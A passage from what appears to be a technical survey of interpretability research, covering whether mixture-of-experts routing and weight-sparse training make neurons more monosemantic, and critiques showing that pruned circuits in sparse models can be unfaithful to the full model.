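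Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts, beat comparable dense models by less than Qwen3-30B-A3B did, which runs 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the test with different concepts. They adapted three mixtures to follow users' preferences, then probed for 20 preferences, such as a formal or casual style. The mixtures again did better than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, including at k = 1.

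Mixtral was an exception on another of their measures. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared set of features, on each model before and after its adaptation. They measured how much the features that belonged mainly to the adapted model also helped describe the original. In the other two families, these features were more specific to the adapted model in the mixture than in the dense model, but Mixtral's were less specific than those of the dense Llama-2-13B. This result does not contradict the probing, because the measure is only indirectly related to polysemantic neurons and Mixtral and Llama belong to different model families.

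### Whether the probing comparison is fair

Herbst and colleagues matched most of the models by active parameters, so the mixtures had several times more parameters in total. To check whether this explained the difference, they compared OLMoE, a mixture with about 7 billion parameters, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE still did better, although it uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token.

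This rules out total size as the explanation, but not the number of neurons. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or about a million neurons. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 350,000. OLMoE's residual stream is half as wide, so each neuron needs fewer weights. With about three times as many neurons, OLMoE could give more features a neuron of their own, and the researchers also have more neurons to search for a good one.

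The search favors mixtures. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so the reported result for each concept is the best of 6,144. Each expert also sees fewer tokens. The average expert receives about 310 of the 5,000, which leaves about 80 for the test. If no expert contained information about the concept, the best of 6,144 would still reach about 71% accuracy by chance. The best of 36 layers in a dense model, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would reach only about 53%. Chance can therefore widen the gap between mixtures and dense models, although it cannot explain nearly perfect results.

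Islam and colleagues acknowledge this bias, especially at k = 1, and say they reduced it by choosing the best component on the test data and reporting its score on the same data. This doesn't help, because a component that did well on the test data by luck is more likely to be chosen. Having about 100,000 tokens per concept makes luck less important, although tokens from the same response are not independent.

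Another problem is that the router could unbalance the samples, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. Suppose an expert receives 190 tokens with the concept and 10 without it. A classifier that labels every token as containing the concept would have an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample for the dense models. Choosing the best expert for each concept would tend to select experts with such unbalanced samples. Their scores would also barely change with k, a pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of monosemantic neurons.

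Islam and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives a classifier that always answers yes a score of 0.5 regardless of how unbalanced the sample is. They still found an advantage for mixtures at k = 1, so unbalanced samples are unlikely to explain all of it. But both studies tested only routed tokens, and the models they compared differed in training data as well as architecture. Even a fair comparison would show only that the concepts are localized, not that their neurons are monosemantic.

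### Experts that serve several domains

Herbst and colleagues also treated whole experts as units. A language model described each of hundreds of experts from the texts on which it had the largest effect, then tried to use the description to distinguish texts that strongly activated that expert from texts that activated others. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. The experts seemed to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects. As with the first SoLU ratings, though, an expert's strong effects may be more consistent than its weak ones.

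In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with most subjects presented both as free text and as multiple-choice questions. For each group, they ranked every neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including its router weight, and selected the top 6.25%.

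Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The neurons therefore depended partly on the kind of text. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it. Some sharing is expected, since most subjects appear in two groups, and a neuron for commas could matter in all nine groups and still be monosemantic.

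The exclusive neurons provide better evidence about experts. Zhou and colleagues called an expert "enriched" for a group if it held significantly more of that group's exclusive neurons than expected from its share of the total. For each group, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched, and they held 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. The average expert was enriched for between one and two of the nine groups. The router also sent a group's text to that group's enriched experts more often than it sent them other text.

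Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts serve several domains but receive more text from those for which they have specialized neurons. This could explain how neurons can be more monosemantic while the experts containing them still serve several domains. An expert with thousands of neurons can contain separate neurons for code and medicine, just as a dense layer can. A short description of an expert therefore probably leaves out some of what it does.

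### Mixing in the router and in combinations of experts

Suppose a neuron would respond to both base64 and Korean text, but the router sends its expert only base64. The neuron then affects the output only for base64, so it looks monosemantic in use, although it is the router that separates the two features. Both probing studies would classify this neuron as monosemantic, and so would the MoE-X tests, which multiply each activation by its router weight.

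This relocation would be harmless if the router's choices were easy to interpret, because researchers could describe the neuron and its router together. None of the studies described here runs each expert on tokens it would not normally receive and repeats the probing, which would help show how much of the improvement comes from the router. If the neurons became much more polysemantic on those tokens, the router would be responsible for much of the improvement.

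Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that routing choices are not clean individually. They studied six mixtures by dividing the residual stream at each layer into two parts at right angles:

h = h_visible + h_blind

The router is a matrix with one row per expert, so its output depends only on the part of the residual stream that lies in the span of those rows. This is the visible part, and the remainder is the blind part. With 128 experts, the visible part has at most 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the stream's total.

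The visible part predicted the choice of expert with about 99% accuracy at the same layer but only about 35% at the next. The blind part predicted the next layer's choice with 65% to 75% accuracy. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer uses information its own router cannot detect to prepare the next router's choice. The blind part also carried most of the information about language, position and token identity. Routing does not prevent these features from being in superposition in the blind part.

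The choice of expert at any one layer grouped many unrelated tokens together, but the sequence of choices across layers was much more specific. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring expert at each of nine middle layers for about ten million tokens. Tokens with the same sequence usually had related meanings, even in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In another model, the token ":" had different sequences depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

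Much of this precision comes from the number of possible paths. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion. Tokens that share a complete path must be similar in nine separate ways, so they are probably related. As a control, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using the visible part, the blind part or the whole stream, and again grouped tokens with the same sequence of clusters. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in each case. Ten examples from a group contained an average of 4.3 distinct tokens with the visible part, but only 1.1 with the blind part and 1.4 with the whole stream. Routing is therefore distinctive for grouping tokens by meaning more than by spelling, rather than for producing interpretable groups.

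Experts active in the same layer can also have a joint meaning. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post about building a language model from very small experts, gives an example in which one unit alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each unit then helps represent two animals, and inspecting each unit only when it is active alone would miss "bird". The commenter expects training with cross-entropy to produce such codes because they let a limited number of units distinguish more things. The commenter suggests training the model to match a fixed target instead.

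The post proposes checking whether pairs of experts occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. This could find candidate codes, but would not be enough to confirm one. Experts for French and for legal language would occur together unusually often if the training text contained many French laws, even if each kept its own meaning. Researchers would also have to check whether the pair's meaning follows from the meanings of its members.

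Such codes have plenty of room in a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, which can choose about 1.4 trillion different sets. Mixtral's layers can choose only 28. This suggests a second possible explanation for Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons look cleaner when routing is sparser. Sparser routing may reduce the number of features that share each expert's neurons, or the models that use it may have more combinations of experts in which to represent features. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that experts could be in superposition with one another, which probing one expert at a time cannot detect.

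## Training with most weights set to zero

In a mixture of experts or a layer with few active neurons, each active neuron can still read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. These models had much smaller circuits than ordinary models with the same loss, and some of their units had one clear meaning across all the training text. Other units were still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

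### Why limiting connections differs from limiting activity

Weight sparsity means that few connections are nonzero, whatever the input, while activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. *Sparse Transformer*, which uses activation sparsity, describes the two as different inductive biases, meaning they push training towards different kinds of solution.

Suppose the residual stream represents a feature as a vector of length 1, spread evenly over 100 coordinates. A neuron that reads all 100 can detect the feature at full strength. A neuron with only four incoming connections, scaled to the same total length, detects it at a strength of 0.2, while interference from other features is about as strong as before. If the feature lies on a single coordinate, one connection is enough. Training therefore favors aligning features with coordinates, even in the residual stream.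 An ordinary transformer works essentially the same if its residual stream is rotated and its weights are adjusted to match, but in a weight-sparse transformer that adjustment would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

Limiting connections also changes what a network gains by sharing neurons. In a dense transformer with 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream, each neuron has about 4,000 weights, so giving every feature its own neuron takes many weights. But a neuron that computes "A and B" needs only three nonzero weights, two incoming and one outgoing, so computing q such ANDs with separate neurons takes 3q.

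Adler and Shavit's counting argument suggests that sharing neurons can't reduce the number of nonzero weights by much. A nonzero weight in a sparse network carries information through its position as well as its value, but in a network of reasonable size the position adds only on the order of log q bits. Specifying an arbitrary list of q ANDs takes about q log q bits, so the network needs on the order of q nonzero weights however they are arranged. Sharing can greatly reduce the number of neurons, but it reduces the number of connections by at most a constant factor, so there is much less reason to share when connections are scarce and neurons are plentiful.

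### Brain-inspired modular training

Researchers had tried limiting connections in much smaller networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space and penalized long connections, inspired by the energy and space that long nerve fibres cost a brain. Their brain-inspired modular training adds this term to the loss:

λ Σ d |w|

Here |w| is the size of a weight and d is the distance between the neurons it connects. If all distances were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so every 200 steps the method swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if that shortens their connections. A swap doesn't change the network's output.

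This differs from the spatial penalty that Ranka and colleagues tested, which makes neighboring units similar but does not remove connections. Liu and colleagues obtained networks simple enough to draw. The network split into two separate parts when two outputs depended on different inputs. A network that learned to combine permutations of four objects used only nine coordinates of its input representation, one of which encoded whether a permutation was even or odd.

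Clearly separated modules sometimes depended on each other. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 split into three modules, but removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the modules cooperate in something like a majority vote. The penalty had little effect on accuracy in the classification tasks, where the largest drop was from 98.5% to 98.0%, on handwritten digits. In the four tasks with numerical outputs, the penalty made the loss 1.3 to 11 times higher, but the loss remained small.

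### How to train a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues set a limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of penalizing them. Most of their models resembled GPT-2, with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates. They trained them on Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive, as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and update its weights with a version of Adam.
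2. After each update, keep the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. A weight that has been zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. Lower the number of weights kept gradually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.
4. At each point where the network computes a list of activations, such as the neurons or the inputs to attention, keep only the largest quarter and set the rest to zero.

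The limit on nonzero weights applies to embeddings and biases as well as to attention and MLP layers, so mixing has fewer places to move than it did with SoLU, which left attention and the residual stream unconstrained. To keep neurons from becoming useless, the researchers usually left each one with at least four nonzero weights. They suspect this makes randomly chosen neurons look more polysemantic, because it keeps some neurons active that training would otherwise have switched off.

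They also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. RMSNorm turns (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), whereas LayerNorm would make the three zeros negative. Zero can therefore still mean "nothing here" throughout the network. RMSNorm can still enlarge weak activations, as LayerNorm does in SoLU models, but it can't change those that the limit on activity has set to zero.

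One component remained dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table takes over some of the sparse layers' work, but it is easy to interpret because each entry represents only how likely one token is to follow another.

Enforcing some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between performance and circuit size, but enforcing too much made it worse. With sparse weights, the models could keep more units active before their features became polysemantic. As the weights became sparser, activations also became more concentrated in occasional large values, which suggests that sparse weights produce some activation sparsity on their own.

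### Pruning a model down to one task

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it has to choose between `enumerate` and `range`, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do each task. They divided the model into nodes: neurons, the channels (single coordinates) inside attention heads, and the coordinates through which each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a mask that either keeps it or replaces its activation with its average over the training text. The model's own weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the masks to minimize

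task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A mask is either on or off, so its true gradient gives the optimizer no guidance. The researchers therefore used the gradient of a smooth curve in place of the step.

They pruned every model to the same task loss so that circuit sizes were comparable, and ran up to 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings. Pruning produced much smaller circuits than choosing nodes by their estimated effect on the task. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

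On average, the weight-sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. At a fixed total model size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved this tradeoff, as the argument about plentiful neurons would suggest. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

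The factor of 16 does not measure how much superposition the method removed, because part of it may come from rotating features into line with the residual stream's coordinates. Many of the nodes are such coordinates, which have little special meaning in a dense model. Arora and colleagues found far larger circuits in the same Llama model when they counted coordinates of this kind instead of neurons. Sparse weights encourage features to line up with the coordinates, which would make a circuit smaller even if just as many features overlapped.

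### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for matching quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an introduction to the work, explains it in four steps:

1. The opening quotation mark activates one of two residual channels, depending on whether it is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One detects any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
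3. In a later attention layer, a head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current token.
4. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The attention head always searches for a quotation mark, so its query, the part that specifies what to search for, can be constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value across all the training text, the loss rose by less than 0.00003 per token.

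Whether the second neuron is monosemantic depends on what counts as a feature. If "single quotation mark" and "double quotation mark" are separate features, the neuron represents both, with opposite signs, like the pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. If the feature is the type of quotation mark, the neuron represents only one. An opening mark can't be both single and double, so representing both in one neuron causes no interference.

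Limiting activity can also produce small circuits. In the five-layer model of *Sparse Transformer*, 11 neurons were enough to recover 95% of the original probability of the word "eat" after a prompt about a hungry character looking for something. The circuits for 15 other prompts had a median of 12 neurons. But each of these circuits explains only one prediction, while the circuit for quotation marks has to work on every example of its task. The quotation mark circuit also has sparse connections, so a person can follow the computation from one node to the next.

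### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A harder task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens and writes the average to one residual channel. Its size represents how deeply the list is nested, and a later attention layer uses it to determine how many brackets to output.

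Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1. A nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a flat list with one gives 0.05. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens also gives 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model. They also predicted that extra open brackets before a list would raise the average, and used a misleading code comment to make the model close a flat list as though it were nested.

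The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Its success is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, because it predicted new mistakes instead of only fitting examples of the task, but it doesn't show that the units are monosemantic. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons. The researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without examples chosen for the task.

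### The mixing that remains

Each circuit is found using examples of a single task, so a polysemantic unit in it can look monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both quotation marks and loops will seem to have one meaning if every example involves only quotation marks. Gao and colleagues therefore examined some units across the whole training distribution, looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest.

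One channel from a circuit for quotation marks was consistently positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers chose this example because it was clear, and they say that not all nodes are as monosemantic. They describe randomly chosen nodes as "somewhat interpretable" and add that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

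In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining mixing. Models might benefit from a small amount of superposition across groups of a few nodes, or the models they trained might be too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

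The improvement from widening the models partly supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first. A wider model could use its extra units to make finer distinctions, as the larger SoLU models did, while some units are still shared between concepts. A more direct test would be to widen a model repeatedly without adding nonzero weights and see whether the same concepts stop sharing nodes. The researchers also suggest adding experts, which might allow more nonzero weights without encouraging features to share neurons.

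In one possible case of mixing between layers, two attention layers write to the channel that represents bracket depth, so the channel might have been combining two different features. Replacing the second layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the first's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing the contribution entirely raised it by 0.004. The second layer therefore seems mostly to amplify the first.

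How strongly a node activates may also carry information. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. To see how common this is, the researchers restricted each node to two values and measured the task loss. Models with more total parameters generally performed better under this restriction. But at a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights generally performed worse, even though their circuits were smaller. The results were noisy, but they suggest that sparser models may rely more on exact activation strengths, so a small circuit could be harder to describe than its size implies.

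### Bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models take far more computation than dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They also tried training a sparse model to follow an existing dense model's computation. At every layer, maps called bridges connect the two models' residual streams. An encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's coordinates, and a decoder translates them back.

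Training the sparse model and the bridges together has three goals besides predicting text. First, the translated activations should match the other model's at each layer. Second, starting in the dense model and switching to the sparse one partway through should give the dense model's prediction. Third, switching from the sparse model to the dense one should also give that prediction. The second and third goals are needed because a small activation error in an important direction can change the prediction.

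A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridge to work out the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, Gao and colleagues took text with a double opening quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for quote type. Making the corresponding change in the dense model made it much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed a channel for lines that start with "if", "while" or "except", which normally end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

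Bridges leave the dense model's neurons as mixed as before, so they work more like a sparse autoencoder than like a way to prevent polysemanticity. Unlike an autoencoder, the second model has its own readable connections between features. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They did find that sparse and dense models have high and low loss on largely the same tokens. The match is about as close as between two dense models with different random starting weights. This makes it plausible that the two kinds of model learn related computations, but models that use different methods can also have high loss on the same tokens.

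### Interpreting individual weights

If each connection has its own function, it should be possible to describe single weights as well as neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in the MLP layers of four models: a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, two models from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Drori reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, most clearly on two of three language tasks, but questioned whether pruning finds what the full model does. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories, but only one has sparse weights.

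The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs that tried to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, a program had to meet two conditions. Keeping the weight only where the program applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only where the program didn't apply had to recover no more than 25%. The researchers also rejected programs that applied to more than half of all tokens.

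| Model | Nonzero weights | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | About 1% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, stories | About 2% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | All | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | All | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages in the last two columns refer only to nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison, and weights in the sparse one were about six times as likely to pass reliably. The dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so it would still contain about eight times as many interpretable ones. But those interpretable weights make up a tiny part of what a researcher would need to explain.

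Each weight in the dense model also tends to matter less, which makes its effect harder to measure and describe. The gap may therefore be partly due to the sparse model spreading its computation over fewer weights. Even in the sparse model, about 90% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have functions that the programs couldn't express, because the programs used only nearby tokens and could not, for example, track whether a string was still open.

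The results also help distinguish a neuron with several inputs from one with several meanings. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, but all these numbers belong to the same broad feature. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has some incoming weights that activate it on those words and others that suppress it on "thought" and "believed". Weights with different functions can therefore help make a neuron monosemantic.

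When a weight matters can also depend on earlier tokens. One weight in the circuit for closing strings stops the model from closing a string too early. No program that looked only at the current token could describe when this weight mattered, and the best scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect. Allowing programs to look back up to eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. This weight would have looked uninterpretable under a simpler definition of a feature.

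### Larger models and cheaper methods

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues' long-term goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. They found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits interpretable. Later studies have used larger networks, but with much weaker sparsity or narrower tasks.

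Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Some proofs used one rule, such as joining two statements with "and", while others used several. They set between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero, so even their sparsest model had about 42 million nonzero weights.

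After reinforcement learning, the circuits for combined rules included components that the circuits for the separate rules did not. Removing these components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the simpler ones largely intact. This suggests that components specialize to some extent, although one specific to combined proofs can still mix several features. The tasks are also artificial, with only nine types of proof, so the size of these models is weak evidence about whether the method would scale to ordinary text.

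Another approach is to start with a trained dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

The numbers computed between A and B act as new units, each reading from a few coordinates and writing to a few others. No nonlinear function acts on them, so they are not neurons. Unlike an autoencoder, the method needs few or none of the model's activations, because most of the information comes from the weights.

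Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. Small errors in each layer added up, and the loss was 3.90. Training the remaining weights a little further, without adding connections, reduced it to 3.44. They also trained a model of the same size with sparse weights from the start, and it reached 3.45. The replacement method used less than 1% as many tokens, not counting those used to train GPT-2.

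They then compared circuits for four language tasks. The two models did about equally well on two of them. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained with sparse weights hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary for the task. Removing the circuit from the decomposed model did hurt its performance. But only about 68% of the weights in both models were zero, and the model trained with sparse weights had no limit on its activations. Its training was therefore a much weaker version of Gao and colleagues' method, and the same failures may not occur in models with 99% or more of their weights set to zero.

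The decomposition also works on much larger models, though so far on only one matrix at a time. Yan and colleagues replaced a single MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and got circuits with fewer connections than with the other methods they tried. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead makes the attention patterns of trained models sparse while preserving the original loss. Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information, but not how many features share a neuron. The paper also leaves open whether imposing sparsity from the start would produce simpler circuits.

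Smaller circuits in a decomposed model don't imply that its units are monosemantic. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers. Four seemed to represent numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to syntax or names. They also found that units feeding into the MLP's nonlinear function often affected one another's contributions, and cautioned against treating every unit as independent or monosemantic.

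## Tests of the circuits found in weight-sparse models

The main evidence that sparse weights untangle a model is the small size of the circuits that pruning finds. The strength of this evidence depends on the circuits' faithfulness, meaning how closely they do a task in the way the full model does it. Pruning selects any small set of nodes that keeps the task loss low while everything else is frozen. It does not directly test faithfulness, so the selected nodes could do the task in a way the full model never does.

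*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* investigates this possibility. Jacob Drori did the work in early 2026 in the Anthropic Fellows Program. One reason for concern was that earlier work on image tasks had achieved good performance from networks with random weights by choosing the right parts to keep.

### Repeating the experiment on stories

Drori trained two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 128 coordinates in its residual stream. The other three had between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates, and between one in 64 and one in 500 of their weights were nonzero. Drori then pruned the models for three tasks:

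- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Two names: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name.
- Questions: end a sentence with a question mark or a period.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because Drori did not match the models' numbers of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

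The pruning also differed from the original. Gao and colleagues replaced each removed node's activation with its average, while Drori replaced it with zero, which gave much smaller circuits in almost every case. Using averages would have increased the pronoun circuits from about 10 nodes to about 100. This surprised a commenter on the post, who had generally found the opposite.

### Four kinds of unfaithful circuit

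Drori first made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the correct answers to "when" for a sentence about a girl and "is" for a sentence about a boy. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to be followed by "when". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, but pruning it still yielded a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with over 95% accuracy.

The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size partly distinguishes it from the nonsense task. The nonsense circuit may also be partly right, because the model needs to detect whether a name is male or female, but the circuit misrepresents how the model uses that information. Still, 30 nodes is a small circuit, and a model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 that pruning could select, so some of them may perform a task by accident.

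The second problem was that one circuit gave the right answer without the attention step that the full model uses to find the name. In the full model, a head in the second layer attends from the last token back to the name, as expected in the pronoun task. The circuit used this head but included none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept for carrying information were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

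Third, some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One node in a circuit for the two-name task was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. Another node, in a circuit for the question task, was negative on questions and close to zero otherwise, so it looked like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

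If researchers label nodes by their activations in the pruned model, a node can appear to have one clear meaning that it does not have in the full model.

The last test used new prompts. In the pruning examples for the two-name task, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender.

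Drori tested the sparse model with 3,072 coordinates. When only "him" and "her" were counted, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. It must mostly match the first name, although the gap means it may also use the second rule to some extent. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required task loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the wrong rule.

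Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning examples would rule out these circuits, but researchers can only do this for ambiguities they have already noticed. Runs with identical settings also led to different conclusions about which rule the model follows.

### How normalization makes circuits smaller

These circuits can be so small partly because the final LayerNorm can enlarge weak signals, much as it may in SoLU models. Removing most of a model's nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides the stream by a smaller number.

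Suppose the full model's residual stream contains 5 units of signal for the correct answer and LayerNorm divides it by 10, so the output receives 0.5. A pruned circuit might keep only 0.5 of the original 5 units. If pruning also reduces the divisor from 10 to 1, the output still receives 0.5. The circuit then appears to do the whole task, although nodes outside it supplied nine-tenths of the original signal.

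Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had found the same effect on a smaller scale. They removed single attention heads from ordinary models and studied how the rest of the model compensated. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, they examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the correct prediction was largest. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, and on almost 99% when they replaced it with its average. They estimate that normalization could account for about 30% of the compensation they measured.

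Using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Their choice of RMSNorm doesn't avoid it either, since Rushing and Nanda point out that it has the same effect. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each pruned model's final outputs to fit the task, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general. The rescaling could strengthen a weak signal even if the normalization layers did not.

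To remove the effect, Drori recorded every LayerNorm divisor in the full model and used the same values in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger for the same task loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 coordinates but, contrary to Drori's expectation, worse in the model with 1,024. Drori had chosen the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all of them.

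Freezing the divisors helped more clearly in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components in GPT-2 Small that become more important when others are removed. Its score ranked a backup above another component about 94% of the time with ordinary LayerNorm and 98% with frozen divisors, so changes in normalization had partly hidden the backups. In pruning, these changes help explain why the circuits are so small, but Drori's mixed results suggest that they are not the only reason for unfaithful circuits.

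### Which of the original findings are affected

Drori faults the pruning method, not training with sparse weights. The results mainly weaken the finding that sparse models' circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure comes entirely from pruning. Drori suggests developing a pruning method that finds faithful circuits and checking whether those circuits are still smaller in sparse models.

Gao and colleagues have better evidence for the individual circuits they examined by hand. They checked the quotation-mark channel across ordinary training text, and used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made. Circuits like Drori's, which behave differently from the full model on new prompts, would probably fail the second test.

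Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter standard, called causal scrubbing, requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text without harming performance. In early experiments, they found this standard much harder to meet than one that replaces nodes with their averages. They defend using averages by arguing that pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. This is probably true of a random set of nodes, but pruning searches for the rare sets that help. The nonsense circuit shows that pruning can find them, at least when removed nodes are set to zero.

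Gao and colleagues also checked that the full model needs the circuit's nodes. This rules out circuits made of nodes the full model does not use, but a node it needs can still function differently in the pruned model.

In a related test, Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. The count was low for every circuit. Many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they mostly keep activations in their normal range, like a constant bias. If they also carry information about particular features, pruning is leaving out nodes that still mix features.

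### Removing nodes at random or adversarially

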